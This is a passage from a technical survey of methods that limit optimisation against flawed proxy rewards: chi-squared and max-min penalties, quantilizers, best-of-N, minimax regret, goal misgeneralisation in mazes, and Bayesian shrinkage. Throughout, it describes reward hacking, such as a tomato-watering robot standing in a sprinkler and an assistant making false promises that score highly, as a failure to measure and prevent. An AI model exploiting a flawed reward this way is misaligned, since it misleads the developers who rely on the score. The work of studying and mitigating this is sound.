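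Laidlaw and colleagues had already derived a similar objective, also based on a valid lower bound. Their weight is √(1 − r²), or 0.92 at r = 0.4 and 0.44 at r = 0.9, and it applies to √χ² without subtracting p². The two weights are close when the proxy is accurate, but when it is poor, Liu and colleagues' objective penalizes departures from the reference policy much more heavily, except for the straight-line part, which it does not penalize.

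Karwowski and colleagues also derive a penalty for finding the best policy overall, rather than the best point on one training path. Its weight is proportional to tan θ, where θ is the angle between the proxy and true rewards. When that angle is measured with each action weighted by how often the reference policy takes it, the correlation r equals cos θ, so tan θ = √(1 − r²)/r.

### What a correlation implies for the running example

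In the running example, best-of-2 gives each reply a multiplier that rises linearly with its score, from 0 at a score of 0 to 2 at a score of 10. The adversary cannot reduce the improvement this produces, so best-of-2 guarantees a gain of 0.58r standard deviations for any positive r. The table gives the guarantees for other settings, with the best in each column in bold.

| Setting | Average proxy score | Guarantee if r = 0.4 | Guarantee if r = 0.9 |
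|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 6.67 | **0.23** | 0.52 |
| Best-of-5 | 8.33 | −0.15 | **0.75** |
| Best-of-10 | 9.09 | −0.81 | 0.62 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 7.50 | −0.11 | 0.56 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.3 | 8.50 | −0.37 | 0.69 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 9.50 | −1.73 | 0.29 |

The quantilizer had the best guarantee when the company knew only k, but best-of-N does better when the company knows only r. A quantilizer's sharp cut-off is far from a straight line, which gives the adversary more to exploit. In this example, no quantilizer guarantees any improvement unless r is above 0.5. Two companies that both guard against the worst case can therefore disagree about which method to use and how strongly to apply it if they know different things about the proxy.

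### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments:

- the traffic simulator
- a pandemic simulator, whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns
- a simulator of diabetes patients, whose proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin
- a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward
- a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, whose proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looks watered

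In all five settings, optimising the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the reference policy, while adding a chi-squared penalty on the occupancy measure gave a higher one. For the diabetes patients, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the reference policy, −599 without the penalty and −47.6 with it.

A penalty on action probabilities alone, the usual kind for language models, gave no meaningful improvement for the diabetes patients or the pandemic. A slightly lower dose of insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. This distinction between actions and their accumulated effects disappears for a chatbot that writes a single reply. The results are somewhat optimistic, because each figure uses the penalty coefficient that gave the best true reward, and a developer could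 not have observed the true reward to choose it.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on their max-min objective in versions of the same environments and compared them with policies trained using the earlier chi-squared penalty. The table shows worst-case true reward in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0.

| Environment and r | True reward: reference policy | True reward: chi-squared penalty | True reward: max-min | Worst case: chi-squared penalty | Worst case: max-min |
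|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic, 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose, 0.9 (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato, 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot, 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policies achieved higher true reward than the reference policy in every environment, and their worst cases were better than those of policies trained with the chi-squared penalty. In three environments, their true reward was lower than that of the chi-squared policies. That comparison favours the chi-squared penalty, the older method, because its setting was chosen by true reward, according to Liu and colleagues.

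Every max-min worst case is still below zero. The reference policy scores zero on this objective, so a perfect optimiser would never score lower. The trained policies are therefore not the optimal ones in theory, and a company that took these worst cases literally would deploy the reference policy. The worst cases also exclude any behaviour that the reference policy never shows, and the possible loss from such behaviour has no limit. In the traffic simulator, the chi-squared policy spent about 0.04% of its time on such behaviour, and the test detected none from the max-min policy.

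Part of the improvement came from better estimation. Both methods use a second neural network to estimate the multipliers, and Liu and colleagues trained theirs for longer. When they gave the chi-squared method the same extra training, its worst case improved in all four environments where they tried this. In Tomato, its worst case reached −1.09, better than the max-min policy's.

### How much depends on r

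Developers seldom know r, so it matters how well a policy does when r is wrong. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the chatbot. In Tomato, the true reward was 0.13 at r = 0.1, 8.24 at 0.4 and 0.37 at 0.9, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, only the policies trained at r = 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, only those trained at r = 0.7 or higher did.

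At r = 0.1, the setting that assumes the least accurate proxy, the policy did worse than the reference policy in all four environments. Liu and colleagues explain that a small r prepares the policy for extreme forms of reward hacking but reduces its general performance. However, the objective always lets the policy match the reference policy and score zero, so doing worse than that also reflects a failure of training. A developer cannot assume that a more cautious r makes the system safer.

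They say they chose r by training at each value and keeping the one with the best worst case. Their results match this rule for the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators but not for Tomato, where r = 0.2 had the best worst case (−0.72). The value they chose, 0.4, had the highest true reward (8.24) but ranked seventh out of nine on worst case (−1.37). Following the stated rule would have given a true reward of 7.79, which still beats the reference policy.

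The rule as stated can also miss the best policy. In the glucose simulator, it picks r = 0.9, which gives a true reward of −48.2 thousand, while r = 0.8 gives −33.3 thousand. One problem is that it compares worst cases over different uncertainty sets. A higher r leaves the adversary less freedom, so the same policy can look safer when r is higher. For example, the traffic policy trained at r = 0.3 has a worst case of −2,795 if r is really 0.1, −268 if it is 0.3 and −22 if it is 0.9. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a labelled sample or minimising regret over the values it might take.

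### Mean squared error and a less cautious q

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the proxy's accuracy by ε², the average squared difference between proxy score and true value over the reference policy's outputs. Developers already try to reduce a similar quantity when they fit a reward model to labelled outputs.

By Cauchy–Schwarz again, a new policy's average error is at most ε times the root mean square of its multipliers. A q-quantilizer keeps a fraction q of replies and multiplies their probability by 1/q, so the mean square is q × 1/q², or 1/q. Its average error is therefore at most ε/√q. The adversary reaches this limit by making the proxy overrate by ε/√q every reply the quantilizer keeps, and rate the rest correctly.

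The assistant's guaranteed true value is then

10 − 5q − ε/√q

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = (ε/10)^(2/3), where the guarantee is 10 − 15q.

| ε | Best q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 9.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 9.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 7.96 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 6.77 |

As q shrinks, ε/√q grows more slowly than Taylor's k/q, so a small ε justifies more optimisation than an equally small k. With k = 0.1, the best quantilizer guarantees 8.59.

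Whether k or ε is more useful depends on how the harm is distributed, because ε is calculated from squared errors and so rare, severe errors dominate it. If every reply does 0.05 points of hidden harm, k and ε are both 0.05. Knowing k then guarantees 9.0, and knowing ε guarantees 9.56. If one reply in 100 does 5 points of hidden harm and the rest do none, k is still 0.05 but ε is 0.5, and knowing ε guarantees only 7.96. If one reply in 10,000 does 500 points of harm, ε is 5 and the best guarantee from it is about 0.5, which is worse than what k would give with no optimisation.

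Squaring also prevents hidden gains and losses from cancelling out, as they can in k. Gains and losses both raise ε, so the bound of ε/√q still holds. However, a reviewed sample that misses the rare, severe cases will understate ε, just as it would understate k.

### Why more draws can hurt best-of-N

With ε = 0.1, the guarantee for best-of-N peaks at 9.31 when N = 42, which is about the same as the guarantee for the best quantilizer. The mean square multiplier for best-of-N is N²/(2N − 1), roughly N/2, so the possible error grows with the square root of N while the average score can never exceed 10. The guarantee falls to 7.75 at N = 1,000 and reaches zero at about N = 20,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss from best-of-N grows at about this rate.

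A larger N makes the pool more likely to contain an excellent reply, but it also puts more weight on the rarest high scorers. Errors on rare replies contribute little to ε, so they can be large even when ε is small. A developer therefore cannot use extra computing power per reply to search more widely without also becoming less cautious.

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs in a method they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy with the highest average proxy score minus β times half the chi-squared divergence. This β plays the same role as the KL coefficient but prices a different measure of distance. The method works as follows:

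1. Draw N replies from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ such that the average of (score − λ)/β over the sample is 1, counting any negative value as zero. This quantity is each reply's target multiplier.
3. Go through a batch of replies from the reference policy, accepting each with a probability proportional to its target multiplier, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the batch runs out, return one more draw from the reference policy.

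Increasing N only brings the result closer to the target policy, whose caution depends on β alone. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the best β is about 0.022. The assistant then never sends a reply that scores below about 9.3, and the multiplier rises linearly from 0 at that score to 30 at a score of 10. The guarantee is 9.33, only slightly above the 9.31 of best-of-42, but it has the advantage that extra draws cannot lower it.

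InferenceTimePessimism has a larger theoretical advantage over best-of-N when the developer wants to match a fixed policy that the reference policy covers reasonably well. Its shortfall is then at most proportional to ε, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The shortfall with best-of-N can be proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best N. Making ε a thousand times smaller would cut the shortfall a thousandfold with InferenceTimePessimism but only a hundredfold with best-of-N.

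Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam, using four reward models. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and N = 8,192, the methods differed most clearly on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model on the same problems, best-of-N raised accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% compared with 12.4%.

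InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparisons also favour the new method, because they set its best β against a single large, untuned N. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gap is small because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is already close to optimal for such tasks. The experiments show that the method protects against a poor reward model and a large N, but not that it beats a carefully chosen N.

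A chi-squared penalty depends only on how a reply's probability has changed, not on what the reply contains. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead combines the reward model's score with a penalty for replies that look unfamiliar, then picks the highest-scoring of N replies. On GSM8K, this method resisted reward hacking better than Huang and colleagues' sampling method, and combining the two methods was about as stable as using the penalty alone.

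### Are these rules too cautious?

All of these rules guard against true reward functions that may seem plausible to nobody. An adversary constrained only by r can choose a true reward that makes a harmless habit disastrous, as long as the reference policy seldom shows that habit. Such caution can lead to losses, which ranged from 10% to 44% in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. They say their rule is most suitable where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential, and suggest treating the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the true reward. If that information improves the proxy, θ shrinks and training can continue from where it stopped.

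Liu and colleagues offer evidence that preparing for the worst case need not lower average reward. For each of several values of r, they sampled 1,000 reward functions consistent with that value and evaluated the trained policies on all of them. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, the max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of r. A correlation also limits the adversary more than a separate error bound for each action would, because lowering the reward for one action restricts how the adversary can change the rewards for the others.

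Their main answer to over-caution is to rule out implausible reward functions. In their Linear Max-Min variant, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In the traffic simulator, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can change the weights but cannot add features. The developer can also see from the adversary's weights which parts of the proxy are easiest to exploit.

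This restriction produced the only guarantees above the reference policy. Against reward functions built from the proxy's features, Linear Max-Min had a worst case of +0.20 in the traffic simulator and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator, compared with −0.06 and −1.11 for the unrestricted max-min policy. Linear Max-Min also had a higher true reward in both simulators.

But in both simulators the true reward includes something the proxy omits, commute time in one and political cost in the other. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the true reward's features as well, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so neither guarantee held. The restriction is a good way to avoid over-caution when the developer has listed everything that matters and is unsure only of the weights. It does not protect against a harm the developer forgot to list, as the false promises in the running example would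 have been if nobody had thought of them.

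## Limiting the largest regret

The worst-case rule does not account for the gains a cautious choice gives up when things go well. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage criticized Wald's minimax rule for this, calling it "ultra-pessimistic" and complaining that it can require people to act as if they knew nothing, no matter how much relevant evidence they collect. He proposed minimizing regret instead. An option's regret in a given state of the world is how far it falls short of the best option in that state, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

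Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, gives a medical example that supports the complaint. An existing treatment succeeds half the time, and a planner tests a new one on 100 patients. Even if 95 of them recover, the worst-case rule keeps the old treatment. The new treatment might still be worse, in which case any policy of switching after good results would sometimes switch by mistake. Only a policy of never switching guarantees a 50% success rate. Minimax regret also counts the patients who would miss out on a better treatment, and it comes close to the common-sense policy of switching whenever the new treatment did better in the trial. A developer who audits an optimised system before replacing the reference policy faces a similar choice.

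Minimising the largest regret can also make poor use of evidence. Manski notes that this rule can ignore the data entirely when people differ on a continuous scale and the planner assumes nothing about how one person's results bear on another's. Sadler (2015) reports that Giovanni Parmigiani found relevant experiments that someone following the rule would never pay for, but concludes that the rule withstands this criticism better than Parmigiani suggested.

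### A case where the two rules disagree

Suppose the company has to choose between a cautious setting and a bold one, and its reward model is either sound or badly flawed.

| Setting | Value if sound | Value if flawed | Regret if sound | Regret if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Bold | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The worst-case rule picks the cautious setting, because its lowest value is 1 and the bold setting's is 0. Minimax regret picks the bold setting, because it can fall short of the better choice by at most 1 point, while the cautious setting can fall short by 4. If the bold setting were worth −20 with a flawed reward model, its largest regret would be 21, and both rules would pick the cautious setting.

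Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that the worst-case rule goes wrong when one scenario is bad whatever the planner does. A tiny improvement in that scenario then outweighs large gains in all the others. The rule's choice can also depend on amounts that the decision doesn't affect. If the reward model's supplier would pay the company 10 points of compensation for a flawed model, whichever setting the company had used, the worst-case rule would switch to the bold setting, though the regrets would be unchanged. In a simulation with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1, Anderson and Zachary found an average cost of 0.329 for minimax regret and 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

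### The regret solution of the running example

Suppose the company knows only that the average hidden cost k is between 0 and 0.2. A q-quantilizer guarantees 10 − 5q − k/q. Under the worst-case rule, the company assumes k = 0.2 and chooses q = 0.2, which maximizes this guarantee.

Write s for √(k/5), the best setting when k is known, so that k = 5s² and the best guarantee is 10 − 10s. The regret of any other q is then

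(10 − 10s) − (10 − 5q − 5s²/q) = 5(q − s)²/q

Both k and s go from 0 to 0.2 together. The regret is zero when s equals q and grows in both directions, so it is largest at one end of the range. At k = 0 it is 5q, the loss from needless caution. At k = 0.2 it is 5(0.2 − q)²/q, the loss from optimising too hard. A larger q raises the first loss and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when q = 0.2 − q. Under the regret rule, q is therefore 0.1, and the largest regret is 0.5.

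| q | Regret if k = 0 | Regret if k = 0.05 | Regret if k = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The regret rule always picks the midpoint between the settings that would be best at the two ends of the range. If a review of past replies shows that k is at least 0.05, the regret rule moves to q = 0.15, and the largest regret drops from 0.5 to 0.08. The worst-case rule stays at q = 0.2 because its choice depends only on the upper limit.

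This solution compares the company with someone who knows k but not which replies carry the hidden cost. A stricter version would compare it with someone who knows both. The opponent could then put the whole cost on a few of the lower-scoring replies that the quantilizer keeps. Someone who knew this would send only the best replies and get almost 10, so the largest regret at a given k would be 10 minus the guarantee, or 5q + k/q. Minimising that regret is the same as maximising the guarantee, so the answer is again q = 0.2. The regret rule is therefore less cautious here only because it uses the weaker comparison, with someone who knows only k. That comparison seems fairer, since the company could have learned more about k by reviewing replies but would have struggled to list every harmful reply in advance.

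The answer also depends heavily on the ends of the range of k. Anderson and Zachary show that when a decision consists of n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. Here q is the only quantity, and the two scenarios are k = 0 and k = 0.2. If someone persuades the company that k might be as high as 0.8, however unlikely, the regret rule doubles q to 0.2. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

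### When a third option changes the choice

The standard objection to minimax regret, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose the company in the two-state example could also switch to a rival reward model. Switching would be worth 0 if the current model is sound and 6 if it is flawed. The best value in the flawed state is now 6, so the cautious setting's regret there rises from 0 to 5 and the bold setting's from 1 to 6. The largest regrets are 5 for the cautious setting, 6 for the bold one and 9 for the rival model. The company therefore chooses the cautious setting, although it would choose the bold one if the rival model were not available.

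This violates a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which removing an option has a similar effect. A player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of those three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. The worst-case rule satisfies this principle because an option's worst case does not depend on what else is available.

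The problem also arises in the running example. Suppose the company's engineers rule out any q below 0.05. The company would not have chosen any of those settings anyway, but the best available guarantee at k = 0 falls from 10 to 9.75, so caution now seems to lose less. The regret rule's choice rises from q = 0.1 to about 0.114.

Comparing options in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three possible states, and setting A is worth 2, 2 and 1 in them, B is worth 0, 3 and 2, and C is worth 1, 1 and 3. Under minimax regret, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Anderson and Zachary also warn that people can manipulate the rule. When firms propose projects to a planner, losing proposals can affect which one wins. A team that chooses which settings a developer compares would have similar influence.

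One reply is that an option is relevant if it would have been the best choice in some state, because regret measures what the decision-maker could have achieved. Anderson and Zachary describe eight axioms, proposed by the economist Jörg Stoye, that together imply minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option cannot change the choice between existing ones if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar axiom. This axiom does not stop the rival reward model from changing the choice, because the rival is the best option when the current model is flawed. In the running example, adding best-of-N would not change the choice, because for every k some quantilizer guarantees at least as much.

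Another reply is that every alternative also has drawbacks. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) points out that requiring the main axioms behind minimax regret to hold regardless of what other options are available leads to expected utility with a subjective prior. A developer who turned to regret to avoid choosing a prior would then need one. The worst-case rule avoids the problem but violates the principle that mixing two options with the same third option in a lottery should not change which of the two is better.

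An iterated form of minimax regret may also help. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a rational rule should have and says that none of the common rules has them all. The iterated rule has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions.

The objection seems less serious for a developer choosing q than for a planner judging competing bids. The developer can fix the range of settings before calculating any regrets, and can check how much the answer changes with the range. A shift from 0.1 to 0.114 matters less than the uncertainty about k.

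### Regret as a training objective

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use regret to train an agent rather than to choose a single setting. They study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner might learn to go to the corner instead. They call this unintended goal a proxy goal, but the mouse is rewarded only for reaching the cheese, so the goal is not a proxy in the sense of a score that the developer optimises.

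In the paper's formal setting, an environment consists of many levels, such as different mazes, and the agent can see which level it is in. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible value on the true goal. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share b of the deployment levels. The rest are non-distinguishing.

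Training usually aims for the highest average value, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the training levels. Real training does not find the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds a policy whose average is within a tolerance t of the best. They prove that if α is no larger than t, one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than bC short on the true goal.

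The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on revealing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α = 0.001, t = 0.01, C = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy is good enough to pass, but it does not show that training will find it.

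Minimax regret assumes an adversary that chooses the levels on which the policy has the most regret. Because the agent can see its level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the minimum largest regret is zero. A policy whose largest regret is within t of this minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most t on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment, so its value there is within t of the best possible. Conversely, a policy that is within t of optimal on every mix of levels has a largest regret within t of the minimum.

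### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these results in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze:

- **Cheese in the Corner**, where the cheese is in the corner on ordinary levels and anywhere in the maze on revealing ones.
- **Cheese on a Dish**, where the cheese and a dish are in the same place on ordinary levels and usually apart on revealing ones.
- **Keys and Chests**, where the mouse gets a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting them.

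They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The standard method, domain randomisation, drew levels at random from the training distribution. The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. One of them, PLR⊥, could reuse only levels it had already drawn, while ACCEL could also edit levels to make similar ones.

Domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of levels were revealing. It needed about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regrets was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

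Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually learned the right goal at a share of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million. This result partly reflects the environment's design. To encourage the wrong goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's observations and the cheese's only once. With the dish encoded once, domain randomisation was somewhat robust even at small shares.

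Calculating exact regret requires the best possible value on each level, which a special algorithm computed for these mazes. Without that value, the methods used the highest value the agent had achieved on the level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. An agent rarely does well by chance on levels with few chests, so its best past result was low and its estimated regret was too small.

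The experiments also support Savage's complaint about the worst-case rule. When the adversary minimised value instead of maximising regret, it favoured mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so the agent can learn nothing from them. They made up about 80% of the adversary's store for most training distributions, although only about 18% of ordinary mazes in Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable. The agents performed poorly even on ordinary levels. An adversary that maximises regret does not favour unsolvable mazes, because their regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that when little value can be achieved on some levels, a policy can satisfy the worst-case rule while achieving no more than that on the others.

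### When nobody can observe the true reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the revealing levels provide a reliable reward signal for the true goal. Their agents were at risk because those levels were rare, not because the reward was wrong. They acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in just these unusual cases.

If the reward is a flawed proxy, the theorem still holds, but only for regret measured by that proxy. In the running example, a false promise that scores highly has no measured regret, so the adversary would not select such cases for training. The theorem would guarantee a nearly maximal proxy score in every situation, which is the full optimisation that a conservatism setting should prevent.

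Another approach is to treat the true reward as part of the level and assume that the agent cannot see it. An appendix to the paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers agents that cannot fully observe their level. There may then be no policy that is optimal on every level, in which case some regret is unavoidable. They prove that an approximate minimax regret policy has at most t + g more regret in deployment than the best available policy. Here g is the lowest value any policy can achieve for its largest regret, minus the lowest regret any policy can achieve in deployment.

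The running example shows how much this weakens the result. If each possible k is a level that the company cannot see, the smallest achievable largest regret is 0.5. For any particular k, some q has no regret, so g is also 0.5. The theorem then guarantees only that q = 0.1 is within 0.5 points of the best guarantee, which the direct calculation already showed. When uncertainty about the true reward is large, g can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. The rule also gives no reason to reduce a policy's regret in deployment once it is below the smallest achievable largest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that would keep reducing regret in these cases.

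The method is more promising when the true reward is difficult but not impossible to observe. If careful reviewers can recognize a false promise when they see one, the developer needs to find the rare situations in which the assistant makes one. A search for high regret could direct the reviewers to those situations. It would still need an estimate of the best possible reply in each one, and the Keys and Chests result shows how a poor estimate can misdirect the search.

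### Regret over an unknown correlation

The max-min training of Liu and colleagues needs a value for r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They suggest that a developer who does not know r could minimise the policy's largest regret across the possible values of r. A policy's regret at a given r is the highest worst-case reward that any policy could achieve at that r, minus the policy's own worst-case reward. The solution for unknown k uses the same approach.

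Suppose the company uses best-of-N and knows only that r is between 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows each N's guaranteed improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of true reward, and its regret compared with the best N.

| N | Guarantee if r = 0.4 | Guarantee if r = 0.9 | Regret if r = 0.4 | Regret if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
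| 4 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −0.15 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picks N = 2, which has the best guarantee at r = 0.4. The regret rule picks N = 3, whose regret is at most 0.09 anywhere in the range.

Comparing policies at the same r also avoids the bias towards high r that comes from choosing the r with the best worst-case reward. But Liu and colleagues suggest the idea only as a promising future direction and have not tested it. They expect the main difficulty to be estimating how often a policy visits each situation compared with the reference policy. The best worst-case reward at each r may be just as hard to estimate. Their policies trained at r = 0.1 did worse than even the reference policy, so a benchmark taken from trained policies could be too low and make the regret look smaller than it is.

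## Maximising expected true value under a prior

Under the worst-case and regret rules, one end of a range can determine the setting, however unlikely that end is. A developer who maximises expected value takes the whole range into account by assigning a probability to each way the proxy may be wrong. These probabilities are the prior, which the developer updates using Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

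On this view, caution doesn't require a separate principle. The risk of a large harm lowers a setting's expected value, so the company avoids that setting if the harm is likely enough to outweigh the extra score. The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one with an even chance.

### Why random error calls for no restraint

In Gao and colleagues' simple case, true value and random error are independent and normally distributed. If true value averages μ, a reply with score s then has an expected true value of

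μ + w(s − μ), where w is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value

The expected true value is the score shrunk towards the average. If μ = 5 and the variances are equal, then w = 1/2, and a reply that scores 9 has an expected true value of 7.

Shrinking the scores corrects a bias that Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described in business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With 30 options it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Software companies that test changes on their users face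 the same bias. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that the effects of changes selected for launch are often overestimated.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank options by their expected true value given the estimates. If the prior is right, the top-ranked option's expected value is then correct on average.

In the normal model, this remedy shrinks every score by the same proportion, so the highest scorer stays on top. The company should therefore still optimise the proxy fully, however noisy it is, but expect the true value to be lower than the score.

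The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar kind of reply scores 8 and has w = 0.8, while an unusual one scores 9 and has w = 0.25. Their expected true values are 7.4 and 6, so the familiar reply is better. *From Curiosity to Caution* penalises unfamiliar replies to account for the reward model's uncertainty, which has a similar effect.

### When the highest scores are mostly errors

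Restraint makes sense if a very high proxy score is more likely to come from a large error than from high true value. This depends on how quickly large values of each become rare. A team at the research programme AI Safety Camp examined this in *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, giving true value and error the same standard deviation and varying the tails of both distributions. Expected true value kept rising with the proxy score unless the error's tail was both heavier than true value's and at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's.

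In another example, the error was normal but its standard deviation varied from action to action. Expected true value was highest at moderate scores and fell back towards the average at extreme scores, because an extreme score was mainly evidence of a large error. Combining several sources of error with different averages made expected true value rise and fall more than once as the score increased, so no single cut-off separated good scores from bad ones.

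### The Bayesian solution of the running example

The company has estimated that the average hidden harm k is 0.05 points per reply. It thinks there is a 96% chance that every reply does exactly this much harm, and a 4% chance that all the harm comes from the top-scoring 0.1% of replies, which would then do 50 points each.

If the harm is evenly spread, a q-quantilizer's expected cost is 0.05. If it is concentrated, the cost is 0.05/q, as long as q is at least 0.001. The expected true value is therefore

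10 − 5q − 0.96 × 0.05 − 0.04 × 0.05/q = 9.952 − 5q − 0.002/q

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = √(0.002/5) = 0.02.

| Setting | Value if harm is spread evenly | Value if harm is in the top 0.1% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 9.45 | 9.00 | 9.43 |
| q = 0.05 | 9.70 | 8.75 | 9.66 |
| q = 0.02 | 9.85 | 7.40 | **9.75** |
| q = 0.01 | 9.90 | 4.95 | 9.70 |
| Full optimisation | 9.95 | −40.00 | 7.95 |

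The company optimises five times as hard as under the worst-case rule, which gave q = 0.1, but still stops well short of the maximum. With a KL penalty instead, the best coefficient is about 0.14, compared with 0.71 under the worst-case rule, and the expected value is 9.67.

The answer depends heavily on how bad the worst replies are. Suppose the concentrated harm would be in the top 1% of replies instead of the top 0.1%, with the same average harm and the same 4% chance. Each harmful reply would then do 5 points of harm, and full optimisation would have an expected value of 9.75, the same as q = 0.02. If the harm would be in the top 2%, each harmful reply would do 2.5 points of harm, and full optimisation would be better, with an expected value of 9.85. In Carey's results for bounded losses, full optimisation is also better once no reply can do much harm.

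Under this prior, the company could do better than a quantilizer by discarding the top 0.1% of replies and always sending the best of the rest, for an expected value of 9.94. Choosing at random never helps someone maximise expected value, because the average value of several options cannot exceed the value of the best one.

But the company can count on 9.94 only if it knows exactly where the danger starts. If the concentrated harm were in the top 0.2%, the reply the company always sends would be harmful, and the expected value would be 8.94. The quantilizer with q = 0.02 would still achieve 9.75, because the harm lowers its expected value by the same amount wherever it lies in the top 2%. The case for quantilizing therefore depends on distrusting the prior's details.

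### Armstrong's defence of maximising

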